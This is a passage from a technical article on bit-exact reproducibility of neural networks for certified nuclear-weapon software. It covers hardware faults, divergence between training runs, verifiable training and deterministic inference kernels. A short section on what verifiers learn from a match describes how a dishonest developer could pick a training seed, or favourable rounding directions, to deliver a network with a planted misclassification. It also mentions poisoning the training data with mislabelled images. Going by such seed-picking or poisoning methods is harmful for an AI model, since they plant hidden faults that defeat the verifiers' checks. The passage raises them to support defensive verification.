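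Still, an FP32 classifier with clear margins will usually give the same label on both devices, even if few of its logits match exactly.

### When the processor goes out of production

The Air Force keeps weapons far longer than manufacturers sell a given processor. The Minuteman III missile, for example, entered service in 1970. The Department of the Air Force still lets developers modify old certified software under its original standard if current standards aren't feasible, and it gives DoD-STD-2167A, from the 1980s, as an example.

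GPU software changes much faster. NVIDIA marks a cuDNN function as outdated in one major version and removes it in the next. TensorRT's internal implementations also change between versions, so NVIDIA tells developers to rebuild the tables that TensorRT uses to convert a network's numbers to 8-bit integers. A new table can change the conversion, which may matter more than a new order of additions. A new GPU generation generally needs newer drivers and libraries, so a program office can rarely replace only the chip.

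The office can postpone the problem by buying enough processors for the weapon's whole life. For a hypothetical fleet of 400 missiles with one processor board each, if 3% of the boards fail every year, the office would need about 360 spares for 30 years of service. The verifiers need boards too, because the final regression tests must run on production-equivalent hardware. If the developer uses TensorRT, they also need an original GPU on which TensorRT's builder can time the kernels. Some spares may fail in storage, so the office would have to buy extra.

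Alternatively, engineers could program a new processor to imitate the old one's arithmetic exactly. They would have to reproduce how the old matrix circuits grouped and rounded their sums, which manufacturers don't always document. The imitation would probably run much slower than the new chip's own matrix circuits, though a chip 20 years newer might still be fast enough.

If neither option works, the office has to re-host the network, which requires a new NSATE or NSCCA. Replacement would probably take years, during which some missiles would have the old processor and others the new one. Two missiles with identical weights could then respond differently to the same image, and tests on one processor wouldn't directly cover the other.

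By default, NVIDIA's guarantee that a TensorRT engine works correctly covers only the operating system, CPU architecture, GPU model and TensorRT version it was built with. TensorRT's compatibility modes let developers relax the limits on GPU model and version, but an engine that works correctly on a second GPU may still give different output bits there.

### Hardware faults

All the differences described so far arise on processors that work as designed. A faulty processor can make even a deterministic program's output vary. A chip with a manufacturing defect or worn circuits can occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Radiation can also flip a bit in memory or during a calculation, even in a chip with no defects.

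Errors from bit flips have no useful upper limit. Flipping the last bit of a BF16 weight of 0.5 changes it to 0.5039, an error comparable to rounding. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and every sum that uses the weight is then likely to be meaningless. The margin condition does not protect against these errors, because its *d* covers only rounding.

A bit flip in a stored weight affects the result for every later input until the program reloads the file. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each number, can repair a single flip, and the program can find others by repeating its checksum of the weights while it runs. A flip during a calculation affects only the current result, and the checksum can't detect it.

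Engineers can catch many such errors by computing every result twice and comparing. Bit-exact inference makes this check much stronger, because any difference means that something has failed. Without it, the comparison needs a tolerance, and ordinary rounding triggers false alarms if the tolerance is too tight. A tolerance of 0.001 would miss a fault that moves a logit by 0.0005, which could matter for an image with a very small margin. The two calculations should run on separate chips, since a defective chip might produce the same error twice, and the chips should be the same model so that their results match when both work correctly.

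False alarms matter here because the Department of the Air Force says in its manual that a weapon system should send a safing command when it detects a failure that could affect critical signals. If a comparison flagged a rounding difference as a fault, the system could make the weapon safe when nothing was wrong. Under the manual, that would generally count as a reliability problem, but few commanders would accept it in service.

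Some GPU faults produce an error report. NVIDIA warns that after certain critical errors, every later GPU operation in the same program fails until someone restarts the program or resets the device. Designers would need to plan for the time without a working neural network, for example by having a second processor take over.

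## Differences between training runs

At the end of an NSATE or NSCCA, the verifiers rebuild the software and compare their build, bit for bit, with the file the developer delivered. They can do this for the program that runs a neural network, but the weights come from training, and repeating the training normally gives different weights.

### Weights as data or as build output

Paragraph 2.1.1 of the Department of the Air Force's manual, which sets the manual's scope, leaves room for two ways of treating the weights.

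The simpler way is to treat the weights as a data file, which the manual counts as software. The verifiers would compute a hash of the delivered file (a checksum so long that, in practice, no other file shares it), and the program office would field only weights with that hash.

A hash confirms that the team has the right file, but unlike a rebuild, it doesn't show where the file came from, because it only compares the delivered weights with a copy of themselves. The team could check an ordinary data file, such as a table of air densities, against an independent source, but the only comparable check on weights is another training run.

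The other way is to treat the weights as build output. The manual's requirements also generally apply to the product of any "automatic translation from a design language to an operational format". The training code, training examples and settings would then be the design, and the weights the translation. To complete the closing comparison, the verifiers would have to train the network themselves and get the same weights, bit for bit.

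This stretches the wording, since the drafters presumably had in mind compilers and the tools that turn hardware description languages into circuits. A compiler produces machine code that does what the source code specifies. Training examples, however, specify the right answers only for their own inputs, so two training runs can both succeed and still produce networks that behave differently on other inputs.

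Treating the weights as a data file fits the text better, but treating them as build output better serves the purpose of a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), because a saboteur could hide a flaw in the weights that nobody would find by reading them. A program office could satisfy both interpretations by fielding a hashed weights file and repeating the training once as evidence of where the file came from.

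If training were treated as a translation, the training toolkit would also become part of the tool chain, so retraining with a newer version would require a new NSATE or NSCCA even if the examples hadn't changed. The examples would become source material for the verifiers to audit. At five seconds per image, one person could look through 50,000 labelled images in about 70 hours, but no team could read all the text used to train a large language model.

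Some steps after training, such as converting finished FP32 weights to 8-bit integers for a small chip, are automatic translation in the ordinary sense. The verifiers can repeat this kind of conversion from the original weights and compare the bits, whichever interpretation the Safety Center prefers.

### What varies during training

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight:

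new *w* = *w* − *η g*

Here *g* is the gradient for that weight, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

| Source of variation | What differs between runs | Does a fixed seed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The random numbers that training starts from | Yes |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when | Only if the program also loads them in a fixed order |
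| Augmentation | Random flips and crops that add variety to the images | Yes |
| Dropout | Which intermediate values the program sets to zero | Usually |
| Kernels | The order of additions, or the choice of algorithm | No |
| Communication between processors | The order in which processors combine their gradients | No |

Using the same seed does not guarantee that examples reach the network in the same order. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, point out that toolkits often prepare examples in several parallel processes, which can finish in any order.

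The order of the training examples can affect the trained network through rounding alone. The gradient for a batch is an average over its examples, so if one batch holds the whole training set, their order shouldn't matter. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this on Google's TPU, a chip designed to be deterministic, by putting all 50,000 training images in a single batch and varying only their order. The trained networks still gave different predictions because floating-point addition is non-associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

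When several processors share the training, each computes a gradient for its part of the batch, and they add the results. The order of these additions, and therefore the rounding, can depend on the number of processors and on which finishes first. In asynchronous training, each processor updates the shared weights as soon as it is ready, so timing also affects the sequence of updates.

### How one bit becomes a different network

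A rounding difference can grow over thousands of training steps because each step starts from the previous step's weights. During inference, the difference passes through the layers only once.

A network with a single weight shows how. Suppose its loss is (*w*² − 1)²/4, which has two equally good minima, at *w* = 1 and *w* = −1, with a ridge between them at 0. The gradient is *w*³ − *w*. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step gives

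new *w* = 1.1*w* − 0.1*w*³

When *w* is near zero, the second term is negligible, so *w* grows by about 10% per step. A run that starts at 0.000001 moves towards 1, and one that starts at −0.000001 moves towards −1. After about 200 steps, both have a loss of practically zero, but their weights have opposite signs.

If the loss were *w*²/2 instead, which has one minimum and no ridge, each step would multiply *w* by 0.9. The difference between two runs would shrink by 10% per step, and both would converge to the same minimum.

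Real networks with more than one layer behave more like the first case, as Summers and Dinneen (2021) found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and kept every source of variation fixed. Then they trained it again after changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount FP32 allows, which could, for example, turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

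The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. Three epochs took about 290 steps, over which a difference that grew by 6% per step would become about 20 million times larger, enough to turn a change in the tenth decimal place into a change in the second decimal place. By the end of training, the two networks' accuracy was almost the same again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

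One-bit changes to the initial weights of a linear model, which has one layer and a convex loss, never altered its predictions on the test images. Adding a second layer made training unstable.

### How much retrained networks disagree

Summers and Dinneen compared the sources of variation by training a group of 100 networks for each source, changing only that source within the group. They then measured how often two networks from the same group gave different labels to the same test image.

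Zhuang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories, with five networks per group. They separated deliberate randomness, such as random initial weights and shuffled training data, from the unintended variation that GPUs and their software introduce.

| Experiment | What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement between two networks |
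|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen, CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| | Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| | Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| | cuDNN kernels | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| | One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| | All sources except the one-bit change | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| Zhuang and colleagues, ImageNet | Deliberate randomness | 0.10 | 14.89% |
| | Hardware and software only | 0.05 | 14.68% |

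Trained networks differ from each other by about the same amount whatever the source of the variation. Rounding in the kernels has about as much effect as completely new initial weights, and combining all the sources adds almost nothing. Fixing every seed therefore helps very little if the kernels are still nondeterministic. Controlling only the start of training doesn't help much either. When Summers and Dinneen kept everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let one source vary, accuracy varied nearly as much as it did without this control.

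Disagreement depends heavily on the task. It was 0.56% for a network that read handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and 20.7% for one that classified ImageNet photographs with 72% accuracy. Using a larger network on CIFAR-10 reduced it to 4.8%.

Accuracy is steady for a statistical reason. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) models the errors as independent, so that each test image has its own chance *p* of a correct answer in any given run. Exactly one of two runs is then right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the image adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of correct answers. With 10,000 test images and 10.7% disagreement, the standard deviation of accuracy would be at most

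√(0.107 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.0023

or 0.23 points, close to what Summers and Dinneen measured. (It is "at most" because two networks can also disagree when both are wrong.) Hundreds of answers change from one network to the next, but gains and losses nearly cancel. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* concludes that, for standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the networks would differ even less in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images.

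A safety verifier can't take much comfort from this average. Suppose a classifier and its retrained replacement both face 1,000 test images, 50 of launches and 950 of glare:

| | Launch images | Glare images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the original | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Errors by the replacement | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Errors by both | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Images on which they disagree | 14 | 86 | 100 |

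The original network and its replacement are both 90% accurate, but the replacement misses 30% of the launches, while the original missed 10%. The replacement corrects 50 of the original's errors and makes 50 new ones, so the record of which images the original classified correctly no longer reliably predicts which ones the replacement will classify correctly.

Pham and colleagues trained a classifier 16 times on the same model of GPU, with the same libraries and fixed seeds. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, but accuracy on images of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. Those percentages equal 8 and 19 out of 21, so the test set may have contained very few camel images, which would exaggerate the range.

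Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy on a single category could vary 23 times as much between training runs as overall accuracy. With 100 equal categories, the smaller number of images in each would alone account for a factor of about ten. The rest suggests that some categories are less stable than others. In a set of celebrity photographs, results varied most for groups with few positive examples in the training data. A missile launch category would also have few real images to train on.

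Sometimes even average accuracy varies widely between runs. Pham and colleagues report that, with default settings, 4 of 16 training runs of LeNet5, a small image network, ended with accuracy below 20%, while the best reached 99.0%. *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports similar failures in networks that grow a picture on a grid of cells, where only three of ten seeds passed the quality check in synchronous training. A developer would discard the failed runs, but a verifier who wanted to repeat the work would need to know how the developer chose which run to keep.

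These experiments used fairly small networks on one or two GPUs, so they don't give a disagreement rate for a large language model trained on thousands of processors. However, training at that scale has more places where the order of additions can vary.

### Repeating a training run exactly

A developer can make training repeatable on one type of GPU. The hardware, libraries and kernels have to stay fixed, as for inference, and so do the random seeds and the order in which examples are loaded. The developer must also record human decisions, such as when someone stopped the training, lowered the learning rate or restarted after a crash.

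The slowdown from deterministic training depends on the network and the GPU. Summers and Dinneen put it at about 15% for deterministic cuDNN kernels. On NVIDIA's V100, Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic training took 1% more GPU time for one common network and 85% more for another. In their worst case, a network with large filters on an older GPU, it took about seven and a half times as long. A program office that trained a small classifier once per release could probably accept even that slowdown.

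Deterministic settings don't make training produce the same weights on different types of GPU. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings, and got different weights on each. They then developed a method that lets an auditor repeat a training run on a different type of GPU from the trainer's.

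The trainer and the auditor both compute each layer in a 64-bit format and round the result to FP32. Rounding removes most differences between their results, but two results on opposite sides of the halfway point between adjacent FP32 values still round to different numbers. The trainer therefore logs the rounding directions for the auditor to follow.

Suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to two decimal places. The trainer's GPU computes 1.004999, which rounds down to 1.00, while the auditor's computes 1.005001, which would round up to 1.01. The trainer has logged "down", so the auditor also rounds down and gets 1.00.

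The auditor shouldn't copy every rounding direction from the trainer. If the trainer gets 1.000001 and rounds down to 1.00, an auditor who gets 0.999999 and also rounds down ends up with 0.99. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for results near the halfway point between two rounded values and marks the rest "ignore".

Srivastava and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. With the log, the weights matched exactly for every pairing of the three GPUs; 64-bit arithmetic and rounding alone were not enough. The auditor needed only about 25 corrections per training step for the image classifier, but nobody could predict which results would need correcting, so the trainer had to log them all. The compressed log took 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 epochs. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times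 as long with logging, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training.

To compare their runs, the two sides exchange hashes of the weights from regular checkpoints. If the final weights differ, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint that doesn't match, which shows where in training the runs diverged. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons.

The method depends on a limit on how much two GPUs' results can differ in one layer, which Srivastava and colleagues estimated from experiments but did not prove. If a new GPU exceeded the limit, the weights would most likely fail to match and the auditor would raise a false alarm about honest training, which is safer than approving the wrong weights. The method also requires the trainer's cooperation and has not yet been adapted to training spread over many machines.

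### What a verifier learns from a match

If the verifiers retrain the network and get the delivered weights, they know that the weights came from the declared code, examples and settings, and that nobody edited the file afterwards or added undeclared examples to the run. An ordinary software rebuild provides similar evidence, which a hash can't provide.

Even if the two networks match, the verifiers still have to audit the data and test how the network behaves, because the same fault could affect both training runs. If someone planted mislabelled images in the declared data, the verifiers' network would learn the same wrong answers. A corrupt training toolkit would also corrupt both runs, just as a corrupt compiler would corrupt both builds.

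A saboteur could also exploit the choice of seed. Suppose a network trained on honest data mislabels a certain image in 10% of runs. A dishonest developer who trained with 22 different seeds would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one network with that error, and could deliver it along with its seed. Verifiers who repeated the run would get a perfect match. To prevent this, the verifiers could choose the seed themselves after the developer has handed over the code and data.

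Srivastava and colleagues consider a similar attack, in which the trainer picks favourable rounding directions. If *n* results fall near a halfway point, the trainer could choose among up to 2ⁿ sets of weights. The researchers argue that the trainer couldn't use this choice to plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every set would still come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

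In the language model test, both sides fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning they continued training from weights that OpenAI had already published. A match in such a case covers only the fine-tuning. A program office that adapted a downloaded model could repeat its own training exactly and still be unable to rebuild most of what the network had learned.

Bit-exact retraining is also little help when the network has to change. If a developer adds 100 new images and trains again from the start, the new network's outputs will probably differ from the old one's about as often as if the developer had changed the seed, since changing a single bit is enough to cause that much difference. Regression testing doesn't suit this kind of update because it concentrates on what changed, and nearly every weight will have changed.

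Under the manual, test equipment software that would otherwise need an NSATE does not need one if the update changes only constants that set the limits of a test. A neural network's weights are also constants, but they do far more than set test limits.

Developers can reduce the disagreement by averaging the outputs of several networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it fell from 10.7% for single networks to 4.1% for groups of five and 2.0% for groups of 20. The deployed computer would then have to run five or 20 networks for each image. Some answers would still change after retraining, so verifiers would have good reason to treat any retrained network as new software.

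## Methods that make inference bit-exact, and their cost

Engineers can make inference bit-exact by fixing the order of every addition, or by using arithmetic in which the order doesn't affect the result. For large models on GPUs, they mostly fix the order, which slows inference because the fastest order depends on the batch size. For small embedded networks, integer arithmetic gives the same bits in any order and often runs faster than floating point.

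### Deterministic settings in the toolkits

PyTorch has a deterministic mode that replaces operations whose results can vary from run to run, mainly those that use atomic additions. If no deterministic version of an operation exists, the program stops with an error. (A developer can choose a warning instead, but the program then continues with the nondeterministic version.)

To make training repeatable, LMSYS also had to use a single method to add up results across GPUs, give NVIDIA's matrix library a fixed amount of working memory, and switch to an older attention library.

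These settings are meant to make repeated runs give identical results on one hardware and software configuration. They do little for a language model on a shared server, because its kernels normally contain no atomic additions and the batch size can still change the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues also caution that results can vary even with the settings on.

Making inference bit-exact usually slows it only a little. According to Thinking Machines, combining partial sums in a fixed order takes hardly longer than atomic additions. Adding numbers to scattered positions in an array is one of the few common operations that become much slower when done this way.

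If an image classifier processes one image at a time on a fixed GPU, using deterministic settings and turning off automatic tuning may be enough to make its outputs bit-identical from run to run.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines rewrote the three main operations of a language model so that the order of additions for each input never depends on the batch.

The normalisation kernel always gives each token to one core. A small batch leaves some cores idle but still finishes quickly. The matrix multiplication kernel uses the same tile size and tensor-core instruction for every batch and never splits a sum among cores.

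Attention is harder, because a long text takes too long to process unless several cores share each sum. The batch-invariant kernel still divides the sum, but it fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. If each piece holds up to 256 entries, then 1,000 stored entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever the load. The server also writes new entries into the cache before the kernel starts, so the kernel divides cached and new entries as one list, and the boundaries don't depend on how much of the text was already cached.

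The server's scheduler can still break bit-exactness. Servers usually process long prompts in chunks, and a typical scheduler fills each chunk completely. Suppose a chunk holds 8,192 tokens and two users' prompts of 6,000 tokens each are waiting. The first chunk takes all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other. If the kernel works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, the chunk ends 144 tokens into the second prompt's second piece, at a point that depends on the length of the other user's prompt. LMSYS's program, SGLang, therefore cuts prompts only at multiples of the piece size.

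The slowdown depends on how well engineers have optimized the deterministic kernels. Thinking Machines sent 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each to Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model, on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a deterministic version with a better attention kernel took 42.

LMSYS ran the same model on one NVIDIA H200 with 256 requests and three attention libraries. The table shows how much longer the deterministic mode took than the normal mode.

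| Attention library | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 4,096 in, 4,096 out | 8,192 in, 8,192 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 42.6% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 27.2% | 30.2% | 35.7% |
| Triton | 55.1% | 44.6% | 44.8% |

The average for the first two libraries is about 34%, compared with 62% for the better of Thinking Machines' two versions. Even so, LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and for work that must be reproducible.

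Gond and colleagues measured SGLang's deterministic mode on another model of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the normal mode. (This is similar to LMSYS's result, since a job that takes 34% longer runs at about 25% lower throughput.)

The same team traced the loss to individual kernels. For one matrix multiplication from that model, NVIDIA's library reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion, a loss of 63%. Thinking Machines had reported a loss of only about 20% for matrix multiplication, but the two teams tested different matrices. Neither figure is a fixed consequence of batch invariance, because the batch-invariant kernel didn't use several features of recent GPUs that NVIDIA's library does.

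Deterministic mode can increase waiting times more than it reduces throughput, because a slower server falls behind sooner and requests queue. When requests arrived at 18 per second, the median request took 2.84 seconds in normal mode and 10.6 seconds in deterministic mode. The slowdown also affects every request in the batch, including those that don't need reproducible answers. When only one of 11 requests in progress needed a reproducible answer, total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

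### Does the deterministic mode work?

In LMSYS's tests, one set of prompts produced up to 18 different outputs over 50 trials in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode. But a mode that is deterministic on one model and GPU may not be on another.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as a beta version. It lists several dozen models on which the developers have verified it, and supports many NVIDIA GPUs as well as some from AMD and Intel. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* supported only NVIDIA's H- and B-series GPUs.

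In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested the first version of vLLM's batch-invariance feature on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant. They call their tests preliminary and didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model on which the original developers had claimed success.

*Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a later problem, in which one of vLLM's automatic tests sometimes fails on NVIDIA's L4 GPU even with batch invariance on. The test runs the same prompt through two versions of the program, one that processes four tokens at a time and one that processes a single token. The outputs should match, and on other hardware they do.

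A developer therefore can't rely on the setting alone. The evidence has to come from tests that run the actual model on the actual GPU and vary the batch size, the mix of prompt lengths and the contents of the cache.

Even a perfect batch-invariant kernel gives the same bits only while the GPU and software stay the same.

### Fixing the shape of the batch

Batch-invariant kernels use the same order of additions when the batch size changes. An operator can instead keep the standard kernels and fix the batch size.

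Keeping the batch size fixed works because most standard kernels are position-invariant, meaning that an input gets the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given size and whatever else the batch contains. *CoRun* (2026) describes a server that adds dummy entries, called padding, to control the sizes of the matrices its kernels receive. For example, a server that always ran batches of 16 would add five dummies if only 11 requests were waiting.

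In tests on three large models, the method produced the same tokens regardless of which requests shared the batch, and processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. It works best when many requests are in progress and all of them need reproducible output. With few requests, the GPU would spend much of its time on dummies.

Padding doesn't work if a kernel is not position-invariant, as with the ring method of adding results across GPUs. Like batch-invariant kernels, padding also ties the output to the kernels of one library version.

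For the earlier classifier of bright spots, padding also keeps the time per satellite image from depending on the number of spots.

### Different numbers of GPUs

A batch-invariant network can still change its output when an operator moves it from two GPUs to four. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) examined why this happens in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

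Large models often use tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's weights among several GPUs. In some layers, each GPU computes complete sums for its share of the outputs, so the number of GPUs makes no difference. In others, each GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their parts together. Going from two GPUs to four splits each of these sums into four parts instead of two, which changes how the terms are grouped.

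With two GPUs, the result is repeatable because *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* round to the same bits. This is presumably why SGLang's deterministic mode covered only one or two GPUs in September 2025. The result on two GPUs can still differ from the result on one.

The team's solution, called Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, arranges every sum as the same binary tree. For eight partial products the grouping is always

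((*t*₁ + *t*₂) + (*t*₃ + *t*₄)) + ((*t*₅ + *t*₆) + (*t*₇ + *t*₈))

One GPU computes the whole tree. Two GPUs each compute half and do the last addition together. Four GPUs each compute one pair and share the last two levels. The additions are grouped the same way in all three cases.

In the earlier BF16 example, summing 1.0, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003 gave 1.0 with one worker and 1.0078125 with two. With a tree, one worker also computes 1.0 + 0.003 and 0.003 + 0.003 separately before combining them, so both arrangements give 1.0078125.

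Zhang and colleagues report that their tree kernels produce identical bits on one, two, four and eight GPUs. Without them, changing only the number of GPUs shifted Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems by more than four percentage points. Operators use the tree kernels in addition to batch-invariant kernels, and either kind means giving up the standard matrix library. The tree kernels don't remove differences between GPU generations, which the team lists as a separate source of variation.

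Pipeline parallelism avoids the problem when a model must be spread over several chips, because it gives each chip whole layers. Each sum is then computed on a single chip, so the number of chips doesn't affect the result. This reduces the memory each chip needs but doesn't shorten the wait for an answer, because the chips process each input one after another.

### LLM-42

Gond and colleagues observed that rounding seldom changes a token, and built LLM-42 (January 2026) around this. Their server generates text quickly with the standard kernels, checks it with a fixed calculation, and corrects the few tokens that differ.

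Suppose the server checks four tokens at a time, and someone has asked it to summarize a sensor report.

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other requests, so the order of additions is fixed. This gives the first token of the answer, "The".
2. It generates the next three tokens with the standard kernels, in whatever batch is convenient. They are "sensor", "has" and "detected".
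3. A verification pass runs the same model on all four tokens at once and computes which token should follow each of them. The pass always has the same size, so its kernels always add in the same order.
4. The server compares the two. After "The", the verification pass also selects "sensor". After "The sensor", however, it selects "reports" instead of "has".
5. The server keeps "sensor", replaces "has" with "reports", and discards everything later, because the later tokens depended on "has".
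6. It overwrites its cached entries for the accepted tokens with those from the verification pass, then continues from "The sensor reports".

If all three tokens had matched, the server would have kept them and also taken the token that the verification pass selected after "detected". Either way, every pass adds at least one reliable token, so the server always makes progress. It sends tokens to the user only after checking them. Near the end of an answer, it fills any empty places with dummy tokens to keep the size constant.

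Step 6 removes rounding differences from the cached entries, which could otherwise change a later token.

A mismatch moves the start of the next check, so a token may be second in the group on one run and fourth on another. The result stays the same only if the kernels are position-invariant. On several GPUs, the operator must therefore replace ring addition with a method that adds in a consistent order, which can be slower on older systems.

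The check is much faster than generation because it processes many tokens in parallel. On an H100, it took up to 0.75 milliseconds per token for small groups and 0.05 milliseconds for groups of 512. But large groups waste more work after a mismatch. The server had to recompute about 7% of tokens with groups of 32 and 46% with groups of 256. To balance speed against wasted work, the team checks small groups from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

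The performance tests all used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on H100 GPUs. When one of 11 requests needed a reproducible answer, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in normal mode and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode. When every request needed one, LLM-42 had higher throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and was 6% slower in the other.

At 12 requests per second, with 2% needing reproducible answers, the median request took 2.21 seconds with LLM-42, compared with 2.15 in normal mode and 4.64 in SGLang's deterministic mode. LLM-42 compares less well when the load is light and every request needs a reproducible answer. The prototype briefly stops all other requests during each check, processes prompts one at a time, and can't reuse cached entries between requests or between turns of a conversation.

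The team confirmed that the method gives correct results on three other models and on up to four GPUs, but did not measure its speed on those models. Changing the GPU or library could still change the order of additions in the verification pass, so LLM-42 does not offer reproducibility across platforms.

The same question always produces the same output, but it can take more steps on one run than on the next because the number of repairs depends on what else the server is doing. This variation in time matters little for a chatbot but can be a problem for software that must answer by a deadline.

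### LayerCast

More precise arithmetic makes differences rarer without fixing the order of additions. Yuan and colleagues estimate that running a model in FP32 instead of BF16 doubles both memory use and running time.

LayerCast saves some of the memory that storing all the weights in FP32 would need. It stores the weights of the linear layers in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 when it reaches that layer, and does the whole calculation in FP32. If the developer published the model in BF16, the conversion loses nothing, because FP32 can represent every BF16 number exactly.

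LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. It probably saves little of the extra running time, since the arithmetic is still FP32.

The team tested it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two and four A100 GPUs, at three batch sizes each. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these six configurations, in percentage points.

| Test | BF16 | LayerCast | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
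| AIME'24 (competition mathematics) | 5.44 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy (programming) | 1.69 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

LayerCast was about as stable as FP32, but on MATH500 its output text still diverged for up to 3.4% of the problems, or about 17 of 500. The paper's phrase "near-perfect" is fair for comparing benchmark scores, but the inference isn't bit-exact, because the logits can still differ in their last bits between configurations.

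LayerCast alone does not provide run-to-run determinism, batch invariance or cross-platform reproducibility, but it lowers the chance of a visible difference in all three situations. Engineers can combine it with a method that fixes the order of additions.

### Integer-only arithmetic

Integer addition needs no rounding, so it is associative as long as the total fits in the available bits. A network that computes only with integers therefore gives the same sums whatever the batch size, the number of cores or the order in which the cores finish.

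To use integers, a developer gives each set of numbers a scale, which is the real value of one unit. Suppose one unit is worth 0.02 for the inputs of a layer and 0.005 for its weights. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so the inputs can range from −2.56 to 2.54. A sum of four products might look like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 | −50 | 120 | 10 |
| Weight | 90 | 20 | −60 | 45 |
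| Product | 9,000 | −1,000 | −7,200 | 450 |

The program adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator. Adding from left to right gives running totals of 9,000, 8,000, 800 and 1,250. Adding from right to left gives 450, −6,750, −7,750 and the same final total, 1,250. One unit of the total is worth 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, so the real value is 0.125.

A 32-bit accumulator has plenty of room for sums of 8-bit products. The largest possible product of two 8-bit integers is 128 × 128 = 16,384, and the accumulator holds totals up to 2,147,483,647, so 131,071 products always fit. A verifier can check this limit for each layer without testing, by counting the layer's inputs and allowing for the bias, the extra constant in each sum.

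A 16-bit accumulator stops at 32,767, and two of the largest products already exceed that. What happens next depends on the processor. Some processors saturate, which means that they keep the largest value they can hold, and the order of the additions then matters again. Take the products 16,000, 16,000, 16,000 and −16,000. From left to right, a saturating 16-bit accumulator reaches 32,000, then 32,767, and ends at 16,767. If the last two products cancel first, the total is 32,000, which is correct. Other processors wrap around from the largest value to the smallest. The order then makes no difference, and the final total is correct whenever the true total fits in 16 bits, even if a running total doesn't. In this example, every order gives 32,000. (In C, overflow of a signed integer has no defined result at all, so a compiler may do anything.)

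### The rescaling step

The next layer takes 8-bit inputs, so the program has to convert the 32-bit total of 1,250. If one unit of output represents 0.05, the program multiplies the total by 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002, which gives 2.5, and then has to round the result to an integer.

An integer-only program stores 0.002 as a whole number divided by a power of two, for example 1,099,511,628 / 2³⁹. Two programmers could then write the conversion differently:

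- One multiplies 1,250 by 1,099,511,628, divides by 2³⁹ and rounds once. The stored number is a tiny bit too large, so the result is just above 2.5 and rounds to 3.
- The other divides in two steps. Dividing by 2³¹ gives almost exactly 640, which the program rounds to 640. Dividing by 2⁸ gives exactly 2.5, and under the common rule that ties go to the even number, this rounds to 2.

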